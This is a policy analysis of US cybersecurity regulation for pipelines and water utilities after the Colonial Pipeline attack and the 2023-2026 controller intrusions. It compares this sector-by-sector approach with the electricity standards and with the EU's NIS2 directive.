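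The first two results closely match what went wrong at Colonial. If the company had been confident that the pipeline could run safely with an infected office network, it might not have shut down. Stronger access control should have caught an unused account protected only by a password. Separating the networks wouldn't help a pipeline that can't operate without its office software, but TSA's definition of a critical system also includes business services whose loss could disrupt operations.

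TSA has had to keep renewing these orders. The Congressional Research Service counts more than twenty cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railroads since the original two. The July directive was in its seventh version by May 2025, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by the cybersecurity company Dragos. Renewal lets TSA correct its mistakes quickly, as it did in 2022, but a future administrator could also end the requirements by letting them expire.

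### The permanent rule

TSA started work on a permanent rule in November 2022 by asking the public for early comments. It had expected to publish a proposal in May 2023, according to Coyle, who blogs about security at chemical plants and other industrial sites. The proposal came out in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack.

TSA's proposal would require pipeline and rail operators to compare their security with a target every year, keep an approved plan for reaching it, and have independent assessors check the results. TSA drew the target from NIST's general cybersecurity framework and from CISA's security goals. Bus companies would only have to report incidents.

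TSA's estimates show how much the burden would vary. The cost per operator in the last column is the total divided by the number of operators.

| Operators | Covered by the proposal | In operation | Cost over ten years | Cost per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline systems and facilities | 115 | About 2,105 | $580 million | $5.0 million |
| Freight railroads | 73 | About 620 | $686 million | $9.4 million |
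| Passenger railroads and transit | 34 | About 92 | $881 million | $25.9 million |
| Bus companies | 71 | Not given | $0.2 million | $3,000 |

The proposal would cover about one in eighteen pipeline systems, but TSA chose them by risk, so they probably account for a much larger share of the risk. TSA would keep offering voluntary reviews to the rest. It also proposed to leave out pipeline facilities at ports that the Coast Guard already regulates, which would remove much of the triple overlap that the Congressional Research Service describes there.

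Early comments came from 35 organizations and individuals, including the main pipeline and railroad associations. Most industry commenters supported a rule that built on the directives, and many praised the switch to performance-based requirements. Their support carries some weight because these companies would pay for the rule, but they commented before TSA had written its text.

Some commenters thought that voluntary measures were enough for now, or that TSA should wait for CISA's goals to mature. TSA replied that pipelines connect to one another, so their security can't depend entirely on each company's choices. It also quoted the White House's argument, in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, that the market often puts companies that invest in security at a disadvantage. The Colonial attack supports TSA's position, because drivers across the Southeast bore some of the consequences of one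 company's weak password protection and had no say in how much it spent on security.

Companies also asked TSA to use existing standards and coordinate with other regulators. TSA replied that it had based the proposal on the NIST framework and CISA's goals, and that companies with both power and pipeline businesses could reuse some of their electricity measures. It also said that it knew of no other rules duplicating the directives' protective measures, and that nobody had complained of duplication when it published notices about the directives' paperwork. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because Coyle objected in 2023 that TSA's paperwork notices contained too little detail for the public to judge the effects of its requirements.

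The sharpest disagreement was over outside assessors. Many companies objected that paying for them would shift the government's inspection costs onto industry, and some said they couldn't afford it. TSA's proposal would require only that assessors have no personal financial interest in the result, which seems to let a company use its own staff if they are independent enough.

Livesay (2025), in *House Homeland Security Chairman Green requests information from TSA on plans*, reported that Representative Mark Green, who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to TSA in March 2025 about its plans. He wanted TSA to assess whether the framework was effective, sustainable and properly balanced against companies' operating needs.

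TSA hadn't issued the final rule by June 2026, and the rule doesn't appear to be a priority. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three TSA rules planned for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. They cover driver's licenses, drones and background checks on transport workers. It also lists CISA's incident-reporting rule but not TSA's cybersecurity rule. DHS could still finish the cybersecurity rule later, but it was planning 24 deregulatory actions, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the administration's push to cut regulation could delay or narrow the rule.

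TSA keeps adjusting its temporary measures. Coyle reports that in April 2026 the agency was revising the reporting paperwork for its surface transportation directives to cover cybersecurity coordinators who aren't US citizens.

### Have the directives improved security?

TSA has changed what companies have to do, but it hasn't shown how much safer they are. In December 2022 GAO found that TSA had no measures of whether its efforts to protect operational technology and internet-connected devices were working. TSA also hadn't assessed the risks to these devices across the transportation sector. GAO recommended that it do both, and TSA still hadn't by November 2024.

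In January 2024 GAO reported that the directives didn't match NIST's recommended practices for dealing with ransomware, even though ransomware was the reason for the directives. GAO also found that the Department of Homeland Security didn't know how widely transportation companies had adopted those practices, and hadn't fully assessed whether its own help against ransomware was effective. By November 2024 the department and TSA had fully carried out only one of the six recommendations GAO had made on transportation cybersecurity since 2018, the one on staffing.

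In its 2024 proposal, TSA promises only "a potential reduction in the risk" of a successful attack. To support the claim that good defenses limit the damage, it cites an April 2021 breach of New York's transit agency, which happened before TSA issued any of the directives.

TSA's directives have probably done some good, since they require operators of the most critical pipelines to follow standard advice by separating networks, controlling access and rehearsing a response. But serious attacks on pipelines are rare, so several years without one would be only weak evidence that the directives work. TSA could learn more by tracking things that change faster, such as how many companies can run their pipelines with the office network switched off.

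### How far a sector regulator can reach

The case partly supports both sides of the argument over sectoral regulation. TSA moved quickly because it already had emergency powers, a list of critical pipelines and working relationships with the companies. When its first detailed rules proved too rigid, it rewrote them within a year. It also adapted the requirements for railroads after technical meetings with the industry. A new regulator for all sectors would have struggled to act as quickly.

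But TSA used its powers only in its own sector, and only after a disaster there. Sherman describes a February 2024 warning from CISA, TSA and other agencies about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government. The group had broken into office networks in communications, energy, transportation and water, and officials were highly confident that it could move from there into operational technology. In 2021 TSA had ordered critical pipelines to prepare for this kind of attack, but it had no power to give the same order to a water utility.

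## What have the intrusions at water utilities exposed?

The intrusions have shown that many water utilities connect pumps and valves to the internet without basic protection, and that EPA, the federal agency for the sector, can advise them but has little power to make them change. The attacks between 2023 and 2026 did much less damage than the Colonial Pipeline shutdown and haven't led to binding orders like TSA's, although EPA had tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections shortly before the attacks began.

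### A sector of small utilities

The United States has more than 150,000 drinking water and wastewater systems. Nearly 144,000 of them supply drinking water, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). About 49,500 of those are community water systems, which supply the same homes all year and together serve more than 324 million people.

Systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer make up 81% of community water systems but supply only 7% of customers. Fewer than one system in ten serves 10,000 people or more, yet these large systems supply 84% of customers. A regulator could therefore protect most Americans by concentrating on fewer than 5,000 utilities. That would leave out about 40,000 small ones with roughly 23 million customers.

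Small utilities have little to spend on security. Willson (2026) reports in *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* that their budgets are tiny and their customers notice every price rise. Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators who run both its water and wastewater systems. The equipment can be decades old, and operators may have to wait for the manufacturer to certify a software fix, then take the plant offline to install it.

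EPA sets the federal limits on contaminants in drinking water, but state agencies do most of the enforcement. Every state except Wyoming has taken on enforcing the federal drinking water rules, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *EPA Publishes Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023). State officials therefore ensure that each system gets a sanitary survey, an on-site inspection of its equipment and operations, every three to five years.

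### What the 2018 law requires

GAO's table has no row for water, but the America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 does require community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks from attacks and natural hazards, including the security of their computer systems. They must also write an emergency response plan, certify to EPA that they have done both, and repeat the process every five years.

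The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. A utility could find that its pump controls are on the open internet with the factory password, record this in its assessment and certify on time without having to change the password. EPA would receive only the certificate. Assessment and certification are voluntary for small drinking water systems, and the law doesn't extend them to wastewater plants.

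Even this light duty has been hard to enforce. In 2024 EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the law. EPA may have chosen to inspect utilities that it already suspected, so the figure doesn't show how the whole sector performs. Large utilities are better equipped than small ones, but some of them also have serious gaps. Also in 2024, EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97, or about one in eleven. Those 97 systems together serve about 26.6 million people.

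Congress has also authorized several programs to help utilities with cybersecurity, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it never specified funding for two of them, the assistance program in the 2018 law and a later grant program for advanced technology.

### EPA's 2023 memorandum

On March 3, 2023, EPA tried to go further with the powers it already had. It told state regulators in a memorandum that existing regulations required them to check the cybersecurity of operational technology during sanitary surveys or through an equivalent process. An inspector could then record a weak password as a deficiency for the utility to correct, much like faulty treatment equipment.

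On April 17, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to strike down the memorandum. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, complained that it would raise water bills in small towns, according to *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023) by ASDWA, the association of state drinking water regulators. Two trade groups, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, joined the case on the states' side.

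The legal dispute was over whether EPA had interpreted an existing rule or made a new one. A federal agency can generally say what its regulations mean without asking for public comment, but it can't add binding requirements that way. EPA called the memorandum an interpretation, which was plausible because the surveys cover a system's equipment and operations, and computers now control much of both.

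*EPA Cybersecurity Rule Challenged by States and Water Systems Associations* (Regulatory Oversight, 2023) summarizes the states' brief, which argued that the memorandum imposed new duties on them and on utilities. The states said that Congress had limited cybersecurity duties to larger systems and that EPA couldn't change the criteria for surveys by memo. They also called the policy arbitrary, because EPA hadn't acknowledged changing its position or considered that state inspectors lacked cybersecurity expertise. They added that an inspection every three to five years would miss new threats.

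The water associations made a similar argument in their own brief, saying that Congress deliberately chose to help small systems with cybersecurity instead of regulating them because it knew they couldn't afford the requirements. The argument from the 2018 law looks like the challengers' strongest. Congress had considered water cybersecurity only five years earlier and set a threshold of 3,300 people, which the memorandum ignored.

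The court never decided who was right. It suspended the memorandum on July 12, 2023, while the case continued, and EPA withdrew it on October 11. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, Fox (2023), who ran EPA's water office at the time, gave the litigation as the reason and encouraged states to review cybersecurity voluntarily.

The associations said they supported cybersecurity rules but called sanitary surveys "not the right tool for the job". In its statement on the lawsuit, AWWA (2023) said that many state agencies lacked the money and technical knowledge to judge a utility's computer security. Both associations also worried that the inspections could make utilities less safe, since state public records laws might force the release of documents listing the utilities' weaknesses. They wanted a system like the one for electricity, in which an industry body writes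 the standards and a federal agency oversees it.

These objections to using state inspectors are reasonable, but they don't show that doing nothing was safer. More than three years later, utilities have neither the inspections nor the alternative.

*State Lawsuit Over New Cyber Rule* (2023), by the law firm Wiley, suggested that the case could also test "creative interpretations of existing laws" as a basis for cybersecurity rules across government. Any sector regulator that applies an old statute to a new technology runs the same legal risk, and the White House's 2026 framework would rely on existing regulators for AI.

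### Aliquippa and the campaign of spring 2026

In November 2023, the month after EPA withdrew the memorandum, hackers broke into programmable logic controllers at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. These small industrial computers each run a pump, valve or similar machine. Some components came from Israel, which was at war with Hamas, and the hackers made the equipment display anti-Israel messages.

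US agencies attribute the wider campaign to CyberAv3ngers, a group they link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The attackers compromised at least 75 devices in several sectors, all made by one company, Unitronics, and replaced the controllers' programs with their own code.

Iranian-affiliated hackers had begun a more dangerous campaign by March 2026. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which seven agencies, including the FBI and CISA, published on April 7 and updated on July 22, describes the method. The hackers looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. They connected from rented servers, using the manufacturer's programming software, and copied the file that tells the controller what to do. Then they altered or deleted parts of the program.

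At one site the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Other changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so a system could become unsafe without its operators noticing. The agencies said that in a few cases the campaign had disrupted operations and caused financial loss. They also said it had escalated, probably in response to the US and Israeli conflict with Iran.

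The government responded with advice. On the day the advisory came out, EPA (2026) encouraged utilities to adopt good practices and offered free assessments and training. It noted that many improvements are procedural and don't need expensive equipment. This is true of the most urgent one, taking controllers off the open internet, but a utility has to know about the problem first. WaterISAC, which passes threat warnings to water utilities, sent the updated advisory to its roughly 400 members on July 22.

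### July 2026

The next wave began within days. On Monday, July 27, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that a pump at the treatment plant had stopped. The city asked residents to use less water, and workers isolated the equipment and got the plant running again within about two hours. Nobody lost service, because the water tower usually holds enough for two days.

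The same attack targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. In Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. They disconnected the devices from the cellular network and ran the equipment by hand. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, and Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed.

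The technique was simpler than in the spring. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the attackers reached two models of controller made by Rockwell Automation, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. They changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords, which locked the utilities out. Many of the devices had no protection beyond a default password, so the attackers had little need for AI. The notice doesn't mention AI, although an intruder did use it in Monterrey, Mexico.

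Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, so some utilities issued precautionary boil-water notices. Two weeks after the attacks began, Willson reported no major problems with the safety of drinking water.

The size of the campaign is uncertain. The FBI had reports from at least seven states by July 30, and news reports later put the number at 12. In late August CISA said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, most often through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. This is a count of targeted systems. One utility can have several, as Plymouth did, and some of the systems may have suffered no harm. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) nevertheless treated the figure as a count of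 utilities.

CISA (2026) warned that the attackers were targeting water systems of every size, including some with mature security programs. Contractors and equipment suppliers had installed cellular modems that might not appear in a utility's records or routine scans. The 2018 law required a city as large as Plymouth to assess its risks, but not one as small as Braham, and even an assessment could easily miss an unrecorded modem.

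### Who was responsible?

The evidence against Iran is stronger for the earlier campaigns than for the July attacks. US agencies have publicly attributed the 2023 attacks and the spring 2026 campaign to hackers affiliated with Iran. The FBI and EPA's notice about the July attacks refers only to "malicious cyber actors", and CISA's late August guidance doesn't name a culprit either.

Many analysts think Iran was also behind the July attacks. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats them as Iranian. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that an anonymous expert said there was intelligence linking them to the Revolutionary Guard. The timing and choice of target are consistent with Iranian involvement. But no group had claimed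 responsibility by August 12, and the controllers involved in July were different models from those named in the spring advisory. Iran is the most likely culprit, though the government hadn't confirmed this by late August.

How easily the attackers got in matters more for regulation than who they were. Michael Garcia, a former CISA policy official, told Willson that experts had known about the missing protections for decades.

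### The same controllers in several sectors

The controller models used at water utilities also run machinery in power plants, factories and city buildings, so a weakness in one model can expose several sectors. The 2023 campaign hit several sectors through one brand of device. The spring 2026 campaign affected water, energy and local government through controllers from Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens.

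The public knows less about the July intrusions. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin that he knew of victims outside the water sector. A state official was also concerned about transportation and energy. Neither gave details, and the FBI's count covers only water and wastewater utilities.

Utilities also share suppliers. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups provided by third parties, so an attacker who got into one could use the same method on the contractor's other customers. At about the same time, Micro-Comm, a water-sector supplier, told its customers to change their passwords after a data breach. The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks* reported that the FBI considered the breach opportunistic, and nobody has publicly connected it to the attacks on utilities.

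CISA advised organizations in every critical infrastructure sector to put remote access behind a secure gateway. An energy company under TSA's directives already had to control access to its critical systems, but a water utility with the same controller could ignore the advice.

### The response since July

Federal agencies have mostly responded with more advice. EPA held a public webinar, and CISA published its detailed guidance in August. State technology departments helped utilities recover, and Minnesota's told Braham that it was part of a larger attack. Officials in several states told McLaughlin that they still couldn't see what was happening inside local systems. California's emergency office said federal cuts to cybersecurity staff had weakened the help available.

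The bill that had made the most progress in Congress, the Water Resources Development Act of 2026, would fund cybersecurity at water utilities but wouldn't set security standards. The Senate's environment committee had unanimously approved it shortly before the July attacks. According to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026), the bill would pay for training, require a report on the sector within three years and let utilities spend resilience grants of $25 million a year on cybersecurity. In September the House passed its own water bill (Walton, *Federal Water Tap, September 21, 2026*, 2026).

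Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar, both Democrats, introduced a more ambitious bill in August. The Water Cyber Shield Act would give EPA the explicit authority that the 2023 memorandum lacked. According to the *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) from Schiff's office, EPA would set baseline standards tiered by system size and risk, inspect a sample of systems every year and order corrections. States could choose to take over enforcement. The bill would authorize $300 million for cybersecurity through each of two existing funds, one for drinking water and one for wastewater.

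This design would answer several complaints from 2023 by replacing a memorandum with a statute, providing money, and leaving the work to EPA where a state lacks experts. The proposal probably won't pass soon. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate environment committee, called the attacks "frightening" but said utilities needed more resources. Her view has some support, since many utilities already fail to meet the 2018 requirements and stricter ones won't give them more staff, but money alone wouldn't require a utility to remove a modem.

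In TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*, Dahvid Schloss of the security company Suzu Labs counted nine bills on water cybersecurity in this Congress and the last. The five from the last Congress died in committee, and the other four had not moved by August. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

Volunteers are filling some of the gap. The National Rural Water Association and hackers from the DEF CON conference have set up a Water Watch Center, which aims to have five security companies provide monitoring for small utilities. Its organizers say it will need federal funding to reach the whole sector.

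### The proposal for an industry standards body

The water associations themselves favor creating a Water Risk and Resilience Organization. AWWA first proposed it after commissioning a report in 2021, and in April 2025 Representative Rick Crawford, a Republican, introduced a bill to create it. A week after the July attacks began, AWWA (2026) urged Congress to consider the bill.

*H.R. 2594*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would have EPA certify one private organization with expertise in running water systems to write cybersecurity requirements for drinking water and wastewater systems that serve at least 3,300 people. Utilities would confirm every year that they complied, and the organization or an outside assessor would check at least once every five years. Fines could reach $25,000 a day.

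EPA would have to defer to the organization on technical content and approve each requirement that it found reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. If EPA sent a requirement back with recommendations, the organization could refuse them and explain why. EPA could then only approve the requirement or negotiate. It could order the organization to address a particular problem, but it couldn't write the requirement itself.

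The two bills would work quite differently from the 2018 law and from each other:

| | 2018 law | 2023 memorandum | H.R. 2594 | Water Cyber Shield Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Withdrawn | Introduced in 2025 | Introduced in 2026 |
| Drinking water systems covered | Those serving more than 3,300 people | All sizes | Those serving 3,300 or more | All sizes, in tiers |
| Wastewater systems covered | None | None | Those serving 3,300 or more | Large ones |
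| Who writes the standards | Nobody | EPA, through guidance | Industry body, with EPA approval | EPA, after consultation |
| Who checks | The utility | State inspectors | The utility yearly, assessors every five years | EPA or the state, by sample |

Supporters say that people who run water systems would write more workable rules than EPA, and that utilities would accept those rules more readily. The model has a precedent in the power grid, where the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes security standards under federal oversight.

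The Congressional Research Service questions how far the comparison with electricity goes. Power companies share a transmission network, so an attack on one part could affect several states. Water systems mostly aren't connected, so a failure stays in one community, though that community may have millions of people. The July attacks weaken this objection. Attackers disrupted systems in several states within days, and the utilities, though not connected by pipes, used the same controllers and sometimes the same contractors.

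The Congressional Research Service is also concerned that standards would burden utilities that can't meet current requirements, and that sending vulnerability reports to a central body would create a target for hackers. Annual self-certification is another weak point, because the 2018 law also relies on it, and EPA found many violations of that law.

The bill's threshold would leave out Braham and about 40,000 other small community systems. The Water Cyber Shield Act would cover them, but that would mean regulating utilities that may have one or two employees. Both bills also put the duties on utilities. A water regulator, whether EPA or an industry body, could tell a utility to replace an unsafe controller, but neither bill would give the regulator power over the controller's manufacturer. Jen Easterly, who led CISA until January 2025, wrote after the attacks that manufacturers and system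 designers should build equipment with secure settings from the start, as ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) reports.

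## Was the sectoral structure itself the cause of these gaps?

The sectoral structure only partly explains why pipelines had no binding cybersecurity rules until 2021 and why water utilities still have almost none. The United States also regulates electricity and banking sector by sector, and both industries have had such rules for many years. Voluntary rules, weak legal authority, and a shortage of money and staff may each have mattered as much.

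### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should follow if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Division by sector | Every industry regulated this way has gaps, mostly where two sectors meet or where companies rely on suppliers outside the sector. One law for all industries closes them. |
| Voluntary rules | Industries with binding rules are better protected, whoever writes the rules. |
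| Weak legal authority | Regulators that can issue binding rules do so. Gaps appear where Congress withheld the power. |
| Lack of money and staff | Small organizations and understaffed regulators struggle under any kind of rule, including binding and horizontal ones. |

Weak legal authority explains the gap in water much better than the gap in pipelines. EPA tried to stretch an existing regulation in 2023 and had to back down, whereas TSA had been able to regulate pipelines since 2007 and chose not to. Lack of money also explains the gap in water better. A city of 1,700 people may struggle to pay for a security specialist, but Colonial could easily have afforded a second check on a remote login. TSA itself, however, was short of cybersecurity staff.

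Voluntary rules could explain both cases. Colonial's password-only account and the utilities' default passwords went against standard advice that the companies were free to ignore. But this doesn't explain why TSA and Congress chose to leave most precautions voluntary.

The best evidence that the division by sector mattered comes from the energy industry. By 2021, power companies had followed binding cybersecurity standards for over a decade. Those standards did not cover pipelines because a different agency was responsible for pipeline security. Days after the Colonial attack, Richard Glick, chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), called for mandatory pipeline standards like those for the grid, but FERC had no power to write them.

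### How the electricity standards work

Congress created the system in 2005, two years after a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It added a section to the Federal Power Act under which an industry body writes reliability standards and FERC, which regulates interstate electricity transmission, approves them. That body is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and its cybersecurity rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards.

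A team of industry experts drafts each standard. Power companies and other interested groups then vote on it. It needs a two-thirds majority, with votes weighted so that no one part of the industry can dominate. If NERC's board adopts the draft, it goes to FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to address a particular problem, but it can't write the standard itself. The pending bill for a water standards body, H.R. 2594, copies much of this design.

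Six regional organizations check compliance on NERC's behalf. At least every three years, they audit the companies that run the transmission grid. When they find a violation, they can propose a penalty, which NERC reviews and files with FERC. The law allows fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation, and in 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations.

FERC's staff also audits some companies directly and publishes general findings without naming the companies, as in *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025), the auditors found that most procedures met the standards, though some possible violations and security risks remained. These audits give FERC better evidence than TSA has for its pipeline directives, but they measure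 compliance, and a company that complies can still be hacked.

The standards sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact, according to how much damage their loss could do to the grid, and set the lightest requirements for low-impact systems. In August 2019, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* warned that attackers could get around the stricter requirements by attacking many scattered systems at once, each too small to fall under the full set of standards.

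More than six years later, in March 2026, FERC approved a stronger standard for low-impact systems, which will require companies to have password protection for remote users and ways to detect intrusions (FERC, 2026). Similar measures would have helped the water utilities. The rule applies to 1,673 organizations, and FERC estimates the cost at $8.3 million a year for the first three years, or about $5,000 a year for each organization (PolicyRisk, *FERC Bolsters Cyber Defenses for Low-Impact Power Grids*).

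### What the electricity standards leave out

The standards cover power plants and the high-voltage transmission network but generally not the local lines that deliver power to homes and businesses. Congress excluded local distribution from FERC's authority. State commissions oversee investor-owned distribution utilities, city councils or local boards oversee municipal ones, and customers oversee the cooperatives they own. These utilities can follow national cybersecurity standards if they choose, according to GAO's *Electricity Grid Cybersecurity* (2021).

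GAO found that electricity distribution systems were becoming easier to attack because more of their control systems allow remote access, but nobody knew how much damage an attack could do. E&E News' *Watchdog finds gaps in DOE grid hacking defenses* reported that staff at one cybersecurity firm told GAO that an attack on a large city's distribution system could cause outages of national significance. The Department of Energy had done less about distribution because it prioritized power plants and transmission. Some states had added cybersecurity to their routine oversight or hired specialists, but GAO interviewed officials from only six state commissions, so its findings don't show how common this was.

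This gap comes from the division between federal and state government, so a horizontal federal law that kept the same division would have the same gap. Congress could close it without a horizontal law by extending FERC's authority.

Electricity therefore supports the view that binding rules can work within a sectoral system. But the standards mostly don't cover small, local utilities, and the large majority of water utilities are small and local. Nobody has shown that the electricity model, which is proven for about 1,700 organizations, many of them large, would work for tens of thousands of small ones.

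### Finance and water

Finance is divided among many more regulators than water, yet it has 15 incident-reporting regulations while water has no cybersecurity regulation of its own. If division by sector were the main cause of missing rules, finance should have more gaps than water.

Differences in money and legal power explain these gaps better than the sectoral structure does. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's computer systems as part of their ordinary work, and banks can pay for the staff to satisfy them. EPA's clearest powers, by contrast, concern what is in the water.

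It is harder to say how well the financial rules work. In a September 2025 discussion held by GAO, seven industry representatives from several sectors suggested that the government develop measures of whether cybersecurity regulations are effective. Their organizations have an interest in fewer rules, but the request is reasonable, because counting regulations can't show whether 15 reporting rules make a bank any safer than five would.

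### The EU's horizontal law

The European Union instead set minimum cybersecurity requirements across 18 sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health, water and public administration, in its second Network and Information Security directive (NIS2) of 2022. The directive generally applies to organizations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover. They must manage risks from their suppliers, fix software flaws, plan for disruptions and control access to their systems. They must also send the authorities an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. For the most important organizations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

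NIS2 is partly sectoral in practice. Because it is a directive, each EU country writes its own law and chooses who enforces it, and some divide enforcement among sector regulators. Some industries also have their own rules. Banks follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a separate EU law for finance, and some electricity companies have an extra code for cross-border power flows. A cloud company that serves banks can come under both NIS2 and DORA, a milder overlap than the one at an American pipeline terminal.

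A utility as small as Braham's would usually fall below the size threshold. The EU law therefore leaves out many of the same organizations that American law does, for much the same reason: the requirements would cost them a lot.

EU countries had until October 17, 2024 to pass national laws implementing the NIS2 Directive. The following month, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing the deadline (European Commission, *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive*, 2024). Nineteen were still late in May 2025, and eight of those hadn't finished by that August (Euronews, *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors*).

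In July 2026 the Commission asked the EU's top court to impose daily fines on Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands for not implementing a cybersecurity directive (The Record, *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*). The Dutch law was due to take effect on August 15, with new requirements for around 8,000 organizations (Telecompaper, *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*). Ireland still had no law later in July and faced a €2.8 million penalty on top of daily fines (The Irish Times, *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines*, 2026). The Commission has proposed amendments to make the directive clearer (Cork Safety Alerts, *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*).

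A horizontal law can be much slower than an emergency order like TSA's. But TSA's permanent rule is also years late, so a sector regulator that goes through full rulemaking isn't obviously faster than a horizontal law.

### Has NIS2 made a difference?

The best evidence comes from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which rates how well prepared each sector is. Its latest ratings, in *NIS360* (Skritaite, Philippou and Komzaite-Kraujale, 2026), show that preparedness was improving steadily but unevenly. Banking, electricity and telecommunications were rated highest. These sectors have had rules for many years and have supervisors who know cybersecurity.

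Drinking water and wastewater were among the least prepared sectors. Both moved into what ENISA calls the risk zone, for sectors whose preparedness is below average and too low for their importance. Their own preparedness didn't necessarily fall, because improvements in other sectors raised the average. Their problems were similar to Minnesota's: tight budgets, a shortage of skilled staff, old equipment, and control systems exposed to the outside.

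Skritaite and colleagues' ratings should be treated with some caution. Their measure of a sector's preparedness includes the quality of its legislation and the abilities of its regulators as well as what companies do, so a sector with long experience of regulation scores higher partly by definition. Much of the rest of the measure comes from surveys in which organizations and authorities describe themselves.

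The comparison between the two water sectors is more informative. Drinking water came under EU cybersecurity law with the first directive, in 2016, and wastewater only with NIS2. The two have similar equipment and budget problems, so the difference in their ratings should give some indication of the law's effect. Skritaite and colleagues rate drinking water as low to moderate and wastewater as low, and they give the earlier coverage part of the credit. If so, a law helps, but only slightly, when utilities lack money and authorities pay them little attention.

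ENISA also surveyed 1,080 professionals at organizations in the sectors that NIS2 treats as most critical. In *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), 70% named compliance with laws such as NIS2 as the main reason for their cybersecurity spending. This supports the idea that binding rules matter, since they help security staff get a budget. Many also reported results beyond compliance, including better risk management (41%) and faster incident detection (35%).

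Security gaps were much more common in smaller organizations. Among small and medium-sized organizations, 63% hadn't tested or assessed their security in the past year, compared with 24% of large ones. About half of the smaller organizations took more than three months to fix critical flaws in critical systems, compared with 23% of the large ones. Smaller organizations cited a lack of money and skilled staff as obstacles to following NIS2, while large ones more often cited old equipment and differences between countries' rules. The survey's overall results are probably too favorable, because 83% of the organizations in it were large.

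There is little sign yet that organizations are fixing serious flaws faster. In ENISA's 2022 survey, 56% of organizations took longer than a month to fix them, and in the 2025 survey the figure was at least 60%. The two samples differ and many national laws were new or missing in 2025, so these figures don't show that NIS2 has failed, only that uniform rules haven't quickly produced uniform behavior. Skritaite and colleagues make the same point about the sectors, citing differences in how each one operates.

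### Why the comparison can't isolate one cause

Sectors differ in too many ways to tell whether the sectoral structure caused these gaps. The electricity standards apply to fewer than 2,000 organizations, whereas the United States has more than 150,000 water systems. Private companies own most pipelines and banks, while local governments own many water utilities and answer to voters who dislike higher bills. Criminals who want a ransom look for victims who can pay, but the hackers who attacked water utilities seem to have looked for devices that anyone could reach. A sector might have few incidents because it is well defended or because nobody has tried to attack it.

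Strong rules may also result from wealth and past disasters. The 2003 blackout led to the electricity standards, and the Colonial shutdown led to TSA's directives. Attacks on water utilities have caused much less disruption, which may help explain why Congress hasn't acted. If so, the strictness of the rules reflects how much harm an industry has already caused, as well as how Congress divided the work.

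Incident reports are too incomplete to show whether the sectoral structure caused these gaps. Critical pipeline operators have to report attacks to CISA, but no equivalent federal rule for water utilities was in force when the July 2026 attacks began. An industry with strict reporting rules can therefore look less secure than one with none.

A better comparison would be between utilities just above the 2018 water law's threshold of 3,300 people and similar ones just below it. A clear difference in exposed controllers would suggest that the duty to assess risks has some effect. Researchers could also compare EU countries, since delays meant they adopted NIS2 at different times. ENISA's ratings don't show differences between countries because they treat the EU as a whole.

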